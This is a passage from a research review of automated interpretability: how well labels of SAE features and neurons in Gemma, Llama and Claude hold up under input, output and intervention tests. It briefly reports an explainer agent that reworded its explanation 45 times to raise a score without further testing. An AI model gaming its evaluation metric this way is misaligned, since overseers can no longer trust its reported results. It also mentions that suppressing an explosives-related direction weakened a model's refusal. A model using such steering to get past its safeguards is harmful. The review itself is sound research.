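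For the output test, the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature held at each of four strengths, which produced 12 short texts. The researchers produced two more sets in the same way with randomly chosen features. GPT-4o mini then had to pick the set that matched the description, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed. The SAE features come from Gemma-2 2B, either from the state passed between layers or from the feed-forward layers. The neurons come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

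| Description | State SAE, input | State SAE, output | Feed-forward SAE, input | Feed-forward SAE, output | Neurons, input | Neurons, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 35.1 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 37.2 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 40.3 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three, raw material | 66.6 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 48.7 | 86.2 | 41.8 |
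| All three, joined | 57.7 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 49.9 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

Guessing inflates the output scores. If the judge recognises the right set for a share k of the descriptions and guesses the rest, the score is s = k + (1 − k)/3, so k = (3s − 1)/2. For MaxAct, k is about 24% on the state features and about 3% on the feed-forward features, the latter within the margin of error of zero. The usual kind of label for feed-forward features therefore gave the judge almost no information about their effects that this test could detect. The best combinations reached a k of about 50% on the state features and 25% on the feed-forward features.

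The test itself may have caused some of the failures. Feed-forward layers change the state gradually, so a single feature in them may be hard to steer with, whatever its description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also call the output test fairly noisy. Still, the combined descriptions did much better on the same features, so the test could detect at least some of the features' effects.

Transluce's neuron descriptions, chosen from many candidates for their high simulation scores, passed the input test (when a neuron fires) 89.8% of the time and the output test (what it does) 39.0% of the time. They beat ordinary MaxAct descriptions by about four percentage points on the input test but only about two on the output test.

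### Why the combinations did best

The researchers read and compared the input (MaxAct) and output (VocabProj) descriptions of 100 features, all of which had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature fired on references to political events and milestones, and promoted words for days, weeks and months. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. A label based on only the input or only the output therefore often leaves something out, even when it is correct.

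The combined descriptions also had an advantage because neither test penalises a description for mentioning too much, and a longer one gives Gemini more ideas for sentences that might activate the feature. Combining descriptions could also lower scores. On the feed-forward features, the input score fell from 50.4% with MaxAct alone to 31.6%, presumably because Gemini wrote sentences about things the feature promotes but does not respond to. A combined description needs to indicate which part is about inputs and which is about outputs. For neurons, VocabProj alone had the best output score.

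TokenChange gets its descriptions by amplifying the feature, as the output test does. VocabProj scored about as well without any intervention, which suggests that this similarity gave TokenChange little unfair advantage.

Descriptions of a feature's outputs can also help to find inputs that activate it. In some of the Gemma SAEs, up to 29% of the features had never fired on the text used to label them, so MaxAct had no activating examples to use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these "dead" features and tried up to 1,600 prompts on each. The prompts were either sentences that Gemini wrote from the output descriptions or random combinations of the promoted and suppressed tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the features of the state and 9.1% of the feed-forward features. In most of the successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the marker that begins a text. This shows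 that the features can fire, but not that they fire in ordinary writing.

Both output methods describe a feature using tokens, which is a problem for features that no words express well, such as those that track a token's position in the text.

### Reading both sides from the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) extends the idea behind VocabProj to inputs. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector e by the model's token embeddings gives a score for how strongly each token should activate the feature. Multiplying its decoder vector d by the output matrix gives the tokens it promotes. The method requires no passages, explainer or scorer. For one Gemma feature, the promoted tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", which a reader can summarize as "cold".

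Many features have no such clear list. Liu and Deng called a feature semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. About 24% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met all three conditions on the output side. These shares depend on the cutoffs, which they set at the median of one layer two-thirds of the way through each model. The classification seems sound, since it largely matched Llama-3-70B-Instruct's judgments of the token lists, made without being given the result (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.83).

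In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the first layers had a coherent list of output tokens, but over half of those in the last layers did. Features with a coherent list of input tokens were common in the first layers and very rare after the first third of the model. Many early features apparently recognise a token, while many late ones promote one. This may be why VocabProj's output scores were worse in early layers, where there is more for an input-based label to describe.

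To test the output lists, the researchers set features to zero, one at a time, on the passages that activated them most, and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. For comparison, they removed another feature of matched size that was active at the same position but had no coherent list. Removing the feature with a coherent list had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02–0.13 for the other feature. A change of 0.8 logits alters a token's odds against an unaffected token by a factor of about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by about 1,200.

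This result is less surprising than it looks from the numbers, because a direction that points towards a token's logit will change that logit unless later layers cancel the change. The test shows that later layers usually don't cancel it, but the feature may also have effects that aren't on the list.

Some of the other three quarters of the features may instead act through attention. Liu and Deng could measure whether a feature changes which tokens a token attends to, or how much later tokens attend to it, by multiplying d with the matrices of the next attention layer. A feature with this role could fire on recognisable passages and get a plausible label about their subject, even though its function is to direct attention. Evidence of this role is the main information that weights add to a label written from passages.

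### From Dallas to Austin

The output test used prompts such as "I think", which have no single correct continuation. Prompts with a known answer allow more exact predictions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the state's capital, or it could have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin.

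The researchers first built a substitute for part of Claude, using a method from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. For each prompt, the researchers corrected the transcoder's errors by adding the missing amount back in, and they kept Claude's attention patterns fixed. With these changes, the substitute gave exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt.

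With these parts fixed, a source feature with activation a contributes a × w to a target feature, where w is the weight connecting them. The target's total input is the sum of these contributions. Drawing the contributions as arrows gives an attribution graph, which shows how the prompt leads to the answer. Even after researchers remove the unimportant parts, a graph often has hundreds of features, so people label them and group related ones into "supernodes".

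For the Dallas prompt, the graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "say Austin". There was also evidence of a shortcut alongside these two steps. Because the graph describes the substitute model, not Claude itself, Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis. They settled the labels and groups before testing it on Claude.

Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the "Texas" features less active but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features led Claude to give an answer that was not a capital. The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

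### What the Sacramento answer supports

The swap is good evidence for an output claim, namely that Claude uses information from the group labelled "Texas" to choose which state's capital to name in this prompt. If the group had only responded to Southern cities, or if Claude had relied entirely on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing the "Texas" group with the California group should not have produced Sacramento. Single neurons in GPT-2 failed a similar test in the earlier swaps.

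The swap does not test the claim about which inputs activate the "Texas" features, because it uses only one prompt, on which they did fire. The features could also respond to cowboys or oil, or fail to fire on half of all texts about Texas, and the answer would still change to Sacramento.

The swap also does not test the label of any single feature, because the researchers changed the whole group. Groups can include features that are mostly about something else. For example, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature in their "Michael Jordan" group that fires more strongly on the word "synergy". Including it is reasonable if it helps to explain the prompt, but a successful test of the group does not show that each member's label is correct.

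Finally, the features belong to the transcoder, which is a substitute for Claude's own computation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) compare it to the animals biologists study in place of people, where conclusions about people depend on assuming that the animals are similar. They accept that the test has some independence from the transcoder, because the answer "Sacramento" came from Claude. A substitute that misrepresented Claude's computation would tend to predict effects that do not occur. But the test's success does not show that Claude has a separate component for Texas. The information could be spread over Claude's neurons in a way that the transcoder happens to divide up conveniently.

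The substitute follows the original more closely in some tests than in others. Without the corrections for each prompt, the largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model matched that model's most likely next token about 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues restricted this test to tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which made it harder than a test on ordinary text. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of removing the first. When the researchers made the same change in the substitute and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A short chain, such as the one from Dallas to Austin, is therefore more trustworthy than a long one.

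### Labels for whole graphs

People wrote the labels in these graphs. The Anthropic researchers sometimes started from automatic labels but, according to Ameisen and colleagues, "generally found human labels to be more reliable". Lindsey and colleagues call even the human labels "very rough interpretations". Fully annotating a graph can take a researcher one to two hours.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to describe and group the features in attribution graphs of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, GPT-5 mini received five activating passages and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, and wrote a description. It then sorted the descriptions into groups, starting with the 50 most influential features, and merged or corrected the groups. This cost about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585.

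Patel and colleagues compared human and automatic groups of features on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature description out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for the human groups and 80.8% for automatic groups of about the same size. In a second test, it had to find the five passages out of ten that activated features in the group, and the results were nearly identical, at 81.8% and 81.7%.

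The first test favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them by comparing the same kind of descriptions. People often group features by their role in the prompt instead. In one of Anthropic's graphs, the model has to complete an acronym, and the features for "digital" belong together because the word begins with D. Someone reading only the features' descriptions might miss that connection. Even for the human groups, the tests used descriptions written by a language model, so they did not compare its labels with the ones people had given.

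A more informative test used 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. For 97 of them, GPT-5 mini produced a group of features for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". In two of the other three graphs, it missed the relevant features, and the third contained none. GPT-5 mini had seen the question and the model's most likely answers, so it could have guessed that a Texas group should exist. But suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely. Irrelevant groups would not have had these effects, even if they were well named.

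The method did worse on arithmetic. Its labels were too coarse to show the structure earlier work had found, where some features track the last digit of a sum and others its rough size. The method is good at naming familiar steps but much worse at working out unfamiliar ones. Patel and colleagues point out that their pipeline ignores a feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections to other features, all of which people use when interpreting features.

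Feature explanations can also suggest what to test. Researchers annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 choose ten that seemed interesting, and found two of the ten interesting themselves. In one of these, the text read "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features labelled as being about rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water. The model may have been planning to name a river, which it did in a longer continuation. Suppressing the river features would be one way to test this.

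### Strong pushes and trivial successes

Intervention can support a wrong explanation if the change is large enough. In a simplified model where a feature acts directly on the output, turning it up by an amount α changes each token's logit from ℓ to ℓ + αw. The odds of "Sacramento" against "Austin" become

exp[(ℓ_S − ℓ_A) + α(w_S − w_A)]

Suppose the logit for "Austin" starts 8 above the logit for "Sacramento", and the feature narrows that gap by 0.5 per unit of α. At α = 16 the two are equally likely, and at α = 20 "Sacramento" is about 7 times as likely as "Austin". If the feature narrows the gap by only 0.05 per unit, which might be an accident, α = 200 gives the same ratio.

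The change of answer is therefore weak evidence by itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues addressed this by using KL divergence to match the strength of their interventions, as in EleutherAI's intervention scoring, and by comparing each feature with two random ones. In the Dallas example, the evidence is that the new answer is a capital. A strong push towards California would not obviously make the model say "Sacramento" instead of "Los Angeles" unless the request for a capital still affected the answer. A further test would be to use the same California features in a question about the state's largest city, where the answer should be Los Angeles. If it were still Sacramento, "California" would be the wrong label.

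Lindsey and colleagues report that their other swaps needed larger injections when the new features did not represent a US state. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the computation. They may be right, but larger injections also come closer to forcing the answer, so these swaps deserve less weight.

Suppression has a similar problem. The researchers usually set features to a negative multiple of their activation instead of zero, although the features are never negative in normal operation. The model's response may therefore reveal little about how it normally works.

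Some of the checks could not have failed, because the intervention technique holds the feed-forward outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so changes in features before that layer must agree with the direct effects in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the effects on Claude's actual answers the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention patterns at their original values during interventions, so the test would not show whether an explanation was wrong about a feature that works by redirecting attention.

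An explanation that fits the result of one intervention may be contradicted by another. Claude normally completes "36+59=" with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. That result alone would suggest that the model adds the remaining digit to itself. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 would have given 92.

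### The price of an intervention

Šekrst and Geld regard intervention as the best available standard but argue that it does not scale, because a graph such as the Dallas one takes a lot of human work for a single prompt. The transcoder also takes a lot of compute to train, though it can be reused. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successful ones.

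Their objection applies less to the simpler output test, which required 12 texts of up to 25 tokens for each feature. That is at most 300 tokens per feature, not counting the comparison texts and what the judge reads. Testing all 30 million features of Claude's transcoder would take up to about 9 billion tokens, which is large but feasible, and no one would have to design anything by hand. A test like the Dallas one still takes a lot of effort, because someone must first work out what the label predicts in a particular prompt and what would happen if a different label were true.

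## One-shot explanations, agents and human experts on the same features

A language model can do some of the work of testing explanations if it runs as an agent, choosing each step and using tools to carry it out. It can write sentences to try on a feature, change the feature's value and revise its explanation. Parkhamchuk and Payne built such an agent and compared it with Delphi, EleutherAI's library, in which the explainer reads a set of passages and answers once. They also had interpretability researchers explain the same features by hand. Delphi got the highest average score, with the agent close behind. The researchers scored much lower, although their explanations were the most careful.

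### Nineteen failures in fifty

The study used an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 20 of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. Parkhamchuk and Payne began by reviewing Delphi's explanations of the first 50 features alongside human-written explanations of the same features. An explanation had to account for most of the feature's activations, allow for edge cases and weak activations, have clear limits, mention any clear effect on the output, and take no more than two short sentences. Nineteen of the 50 failed at least one of these criteria.

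| Failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Long lists of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Missed that the feature is mainly about output | 7 | A description of inputs for a feature that anticipates words to do with applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words on weekdays and time ranges, for a feature about times in event announcements |

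Nine of the 50 explanations were wrong about the inputs in some way, while the three unclear ones were correct but hard to use, so the 38% failure rate includes explanations that were not false. The sample is also small, and sampling error alone means the true failure rate could be anywhere between about 26% and 52%.

### What the agent did

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which also wrote Delphi's explanations and did the scoring. It worked much as a researcher does on Neuronpedia. It first collected the feature's top passages, samples from lower in the activation range, and the tokens the feature promotes. It then wrote a hypothesis and tested it on new text, some of which should activate the feature if the hypothesis was right and some of which should not. The agent also wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the element under test, and cases meant to disprove the hypothesis.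 For example, it used sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" was enough to activate one feature, and found that the feature was about recorded evidence.

Other tools let the agent turn the feature up or down while Gemma generated text, score a draft explanation by detection and fuzzing, and save observations. The agent needed these notes because it tended to forget early findings in runs of up to 350,000 tokens.

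The agent corrected some of Delphi's mistakes. Delphi had explained one feature as firing on the preposition "on", but the agent found that it fired on nouns related to television. However, giving the agent access to the scores changed its behaviour. On another feature, it tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded its explanation 45 times to try to gain 2%, without running further tests. It seldom used steering, since nothing it learned that way raised its scores. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and Delphi, so better scores did not require better investigation.

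The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. EleutherAI estimated that a million one-shot explanations would cost $200, or $0.0002 each, so the agent is thousands of times as expensive.

### The comparison on 27 features

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
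| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

Delphi and the agent scored almost the same. Their scores correlated at 0.81 across features. Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute this correlation to similar styles of explanation, but the same features may also have been hard for both.

Almost all of the experts' shortfall was on detection and fuzzing, where a language model has to read the explanation and apply it. On embedding, which only measures how similar the explanation is to the passages, they were less than two points behind. The experts had evidently identified the right subject matter, but embedding is too crude a measure to show that their explanations were as good as the others.

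A fuller explanation can score lower than a simpler one. For one feature, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. An expert's explanation, that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far" and also on "to" in "to date", scored 59%.

Suppose half of the test passages activated the feature, as in EleutherAI's usual test. The expert's explanation fits every passage that Delphi's fits, and the two phrases it adds are rare in random text, so a scorer that applied it as written should also have got about 97.5%. The scorer got 59%, so it must have misapplied the explanation. It could have reached that score by rejecting 82% of the activating passages or by accepting 82% of the others. The second is plausible because nearly every English passage contains "to" or "so".

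### Messy features or a poor scorer

Parkhamchuk and Payne see the results as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores. Many SAE features may have no clean meaning that a sentence can express, in which case no method can score well on them. To check this, they measured what share of a feature's total activation falls on its most common token. The best method averaged 91.6% on the five features where this share was at least half, and 76.7% on the five where it was below a tenth.

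This may explain why the agent did not beat Delphi, but it cannot explain why the experts did worse than Delphi on the same features. Even on the five most concentrated features, where a short phrase should be enough, the experts averaged 70.0% and Delphi 89.5%.

The scorer is a more likely cause of that gap. Human explanations don't always score badly, since EleutherAI's human writer had matched Llama 3.1 70B on detection. The experts in this study wrote to satisfy the five criteria, so they included exceptions, limits and effects on the output. The scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, apparently had trouble applying explanations with so many conditions. One expert's explanation of a feature, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, held up in manual tests but scored 30.5% on detection. That is far worse than guessing, so the scorer must have drawn the wrong conclusions from it.

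However, scorer error does not explain every low score. For the feature that anticipates words related to applications, the expert's explanation scored 55% and Delphi's scored 85.5%. The expert described the feature's effect on the output, but detection tests claims about inputs. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider all the automated explanations of such features wrong, but Delphi's seems to have described the inputs fairly accurately and left out the feature's function.

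The study used only one scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving the experts' explanations to a stronger model, or to people, would help show how much of the gap is due to the scorer.

### The other 98% of activations

The experts wrote longer explanations partly because they looked beyond the top passages. According to Parkhamchuk and Payne, the weaker activations make up over 98% of the total and are much noisier than the top ones. They recorded activations on 30 million tokens, so a feature that fires on one token in 1,000 would fire 30,000 times, and its 40 strongest activations would be 0.13% of these.

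Suppose an explanation fits all of the strongest 2% of activations and 40% of the rest. Its recall is then

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.41

so it misses most of what activates the feature, although it fits every top passage. Someone who samples the whole range will notice this and add qualifications, which make the explanation harder for a scorer to apply.

### Agents that report larger gains

Other projects have reported clearer benefits from letting a model run experiments. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write four rival explanations of each feature from the ten passages that activated it most. GPT-5 then wrote text to test each explanation, checked how strongly the text activated the feature, and either accepted, rejected or revised the explanation or tried another text. The researchers compared the results with Neuronpedia-style explanations, also by GPT-5, on ten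 features from each of four layers in three models.

Averaged over the 12 layers, generative accuracy (the share of new texts, written from an explanation, that activated the feature) rose from 0.30 to 0.59. Accuracy in predicting activations on existing text rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain was on the task the agent had practised, since its loop consists of writing text to activate the feature. Generative tests also favour overly narrow explanations.

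Some of the narrowing was clearly right, though. The one-shot explanation of a Qwen feature was "English negative contractions", but "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature, so the agent limited the explanation to "can't". For a Gemma feature about locks in computer code, the agent tried the sentence "He turned the lock on the door" and found no activation. But the agent's final explanations are often hard to read, with notes such as "orthography/punctuation/newline robust", and some would probably fail Parkhamchuk and Payne's test of clarity.

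In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) tested each explanation on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. Their agent used seven measures to find weaknesses in the explanation and revised it up to four times. A revised version ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

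These figures are weak evidence that revision improves explanations. If an original and four revisions were all equally good, one of the revisions would come first 80% of the time by chance. Gemini's result is almost exactly 80%, and Claude's is too close to that to mean much with 60 features. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first more often than any single round of revision did. The same seven measures both guided the revisions and chose the winner, so generating five one-shot explanations and keeping the best might have worked just as well.

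The individual cases are more persuasive. A one-shot explanation described one feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, and every revision added that the text was informal French. The agent can also report that a feature has no single explanation. For one feature, "coding snippets and equations" and terms from medical research did about equally well, and the agent flagged the feature as polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) allows for this by sorting a neuron's top passages into groups and explaining each group separately. If features often have several meanings, this is better than searching for one sentence that covers them all.

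Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also used an agent to find features. Given prompts in several languages, for example, the agent looked for features that were significantly more active on one language than on the others, and a language model then discarded at least 96% of the candidates. This search does not depend on existing feature labels being correct. In a safety test, the researchers suppressed a direction found with prompts about explosives, and the model became less likely to refuse one such request while still refusing an unrelated one. This suggests a specific effect, but the test used single prompts and a very strong intervention, at −50 times the feature's direction.

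### Experts judging the explanations

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people directly whether explanations failed because of the features or the explainers. Their software shows a feature's activating passages beside explanations by three language models. Three interpretability researchers used it to sort the 16,384 features of a Gemma-2-9B SAE. They judged 45–51% of the features to be well explained. They attributed 84–90% of the failures to the SAE, mostly because the passages had no coherent pattern, and the rest to explainers that had missed a pattern.

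Each expert spent about two hours on the task and assigned only 85 to 106 of the 16,384 features to a final category by hand. A classifier extended their judgements to the rest. To check the labels, one of the paper's authors, working with Claude Opus 4.8, labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. Against this reference, the experts' own labels had an average F1 of 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's had only 0.23 to 0.29. The figures for all the features are therefore very rough. Among the features they sorted by hand, all three experts also blamed the SAE for most of the failures. Two of them most often found no coherent pattern, while the third more often found one concept split arbitrarily between two features.

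"No coherent pattern" means only that an expert saw none in the passages on the screen. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features and features that are mainly about output may deserve a separate category. One expert first rejected the explanation "missing" for a feature because few passages seemed to fit, then accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues suspect that the explanation had biased this expert. It is hard to tell from the passages alone whether someone has found a subtle pattern or imagined one, and another expert wanted to enter new text to find out.

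Arbitrary splits are easier to attribute to the SAE. One feature fired on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", for which the SAE had a separate feature. The obvious explanation, words beginning with "sta", fails for "state" only because of how the SAE happened to divide up the words. Reading either feature's passages alone would not have revealed this exception.

Automatic scores were a poor substitute for the experts' judgment. When Kim and colleagues sorted the features by score thresholds alone, 58% of those with the reference label "incoherent" were classified as "well explained".

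In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on the vectors that a medical search system uses to represent questions and documents. A small medical model, MedGemma 4B, described the features and then predicted from the descriptions which texts would activate them. Its predictions had an average correlation with real activation of 0.44 on the collection used for training, and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five others. Five medical experts made the same kind of prediction for 30 features, and their averaged predictions had a correlation of 0.81. Out of 30 passages, they missed three activating ones and had no false alarms.

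The researchers drew the experts' 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the experts saw only descriptions that had already worked well for a model. The study's main SAE had 3,072 features, of which 60 would be the top 2%. The 0.44 is an average over a much wider range of features, so the comparison doesn't show that people are almost twice as good as MedGemma at applying explanations. The experts' result shows that the best descriptions also make sense to specialists, but it gives little information about a typical one.

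The test was also small and fairly easy. With 30 passages, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.63 and 0.91. In the automatic version of the task, a passage counted as activating only if the feature was among the 20 strongest on it, which leaves out weak activations, a major source of difficulty. A much better comparison would use a random sample of features and have the experts and MedGemma judge the same passages.

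### Goodfire's case for neurons

If SAE features are often incoherent, the cause could be the network or the SAE. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the networks are mostly fine. He started OpenAI's project to explain GPT-2's neurons and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related functions. He does not yet understand 2–4%. On this view, researchers gave up on neurons too early because their tools were poor, and then trained SAEs to separate functions that were already mostly separate.

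Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons extending what they already detect. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the final neuron's passages might call it incoherent. His other main example, a neuron for the Titanic, also seemed to detect unrelated things. Often it was detecting that "boat" would come next. His tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

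Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a similar example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron adds "John" to the output both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have almost nothing in common, and the neuron's published description, by Choi and colleagues, does not mention John. The fault here is clearly in the explanation, not the neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, but a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

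Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence. Agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them. Another model used the descriptions to tell activating passages from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is an easy test because it included no near misses. The descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection, which would be difficult if the descriptions were badly wrong about strong activations.

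Both Goodfire papers put less weight on weak activations than Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts did. Tigges and colleagues have some justification for this, because setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers to zero on each pass raised its loss by only 2.9%. If the same holds for SAE features, an explanation that ignores noisy weak activations may not fully describe which inputs activate the feature, but may still cover most of what the model uses.

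Cammarata acknowledges that his 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how far down the activation range one looks. The Titanic neuron, for example, activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines, and reviewers might disagree about whether these are related. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

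EleutherAI's finding that SAE features are easier to explain than neurons is also some evidence against Goodfire's view. The explainer saw only inputs and never ran an experiment, which can miss a lot, as the "John" neuron shows. But this limitation applied to both neurons and SAE features, and the explanations of SAE features were still better. The 45–51% in DECODE and Cammarata's 90% are not directly comparable, since they concern different models, units and parts of the activation range. Testing Goodfire's view properly would require the same agents and judges to work on the neurons and SAE features of one model.

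Even a correct label for every neuron would not make it easy to explain what a model does on a given token, because someone would still have to work out how the active neurons combine. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons must stay active in each of 23 open models to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000.

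## Published labels tried on other languages, scripts and wordings

A label such as "diseases and conditions" doesn't mention a language. Taken literally, it means that the feature fires on text about disease in English, Russian or Serbian, however the text is worded. But the explainer model wrote the label from a limited set of passages, which left out most other kinds of text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether labels from Neuronpedia hold this broadly. Features that had fired on a sentence in both English and Russian often failed to fire on its Serbian translation, and in the deeper layers they failed more often in one Serbian alphabet than in the other.

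### One sentence in two alphabets

Serbian is commonly written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without losing anything. The two versions of a sentence have the same words in the same order, so a feature that responds only to meaning should respond equally to both. Any difference in response must come from the characters or from how the model splits them into tokens. Translation can't isolate the effect of script because it also changes the vocabulary and grammar.

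*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that writing other languages in Latin letters almost completely changed which language-associated units were active. This is a weaker test because, as Karne points out, models rarely encounter such text. The test therefore changes both the script and how unusual the text is.

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated news, educational and travel texts, and used each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded the English sentences and translated the new versions. Native speakers checked the results and corrected 4% of the English rewordings, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian, usually by changing one to three words.

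Karne used Gemma-3-27B and SAEs of 16,384 features, and recorded which features fired on the last token of each sentence. The sets were compared using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two sets of 20 features with 17 in common would score 17/23, or 0.74. Averaged over all layers, the same Serbian sentence in two alphabets scored 0.73, an English sentence and its rewording 0.63, and a Serbian sentence and its Russian translation 0.50. An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation still scored 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Many features therefore respond to something that survives translation, and it is reasonable to expect their labels to hold in more than one language.

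### What counted as a miss

Neuronpedia had labels for four of the model's 62 layers. Karne paired a feature with a sentence if the feature fired on both the English original and the reworded Russian version. The two versions differ in alphabet, language and wording, so the feature was probably responding to the content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then sorted the labels, and Karne kept only those about a topic or meaning. This removed a third of the 5,238 labels, mostly ones about spelling, formatting or particular tokens. A label such as "Cyrillic characters" doesn't predict that the feature will fire on Latin text, so counting that as a failure would be unfair.

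The remaining labels gave 6,843 pairs of a feature and a sentence. A pair was a miss if the feature did not fire on another version of the sentence. The table shows the percentage of misses, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8 (12.4–18.6) | 9.2 (7.0–11.7) | 9.1 (7.7–10.5) | 7.3 (5.8–9.0) |
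| Russian, original | 16.6 (12.5–22.0) | 13.7 (11.4–16.6) | 15.6 (14.0–17.3) | 15.4 (13.3–17.6) |
| Serbian, Latin | 20.8 (15.8–27.5) | 20.4 (18.2–23.4) | 22.2 (19.9–24.6) | 25.6 (22.1–29.6) |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 21.3 (15.7–29.0) | 22.6 (20.4–25.1) | 25.9 (23.4–28.7) | 34.6 (30.7–38.6) |
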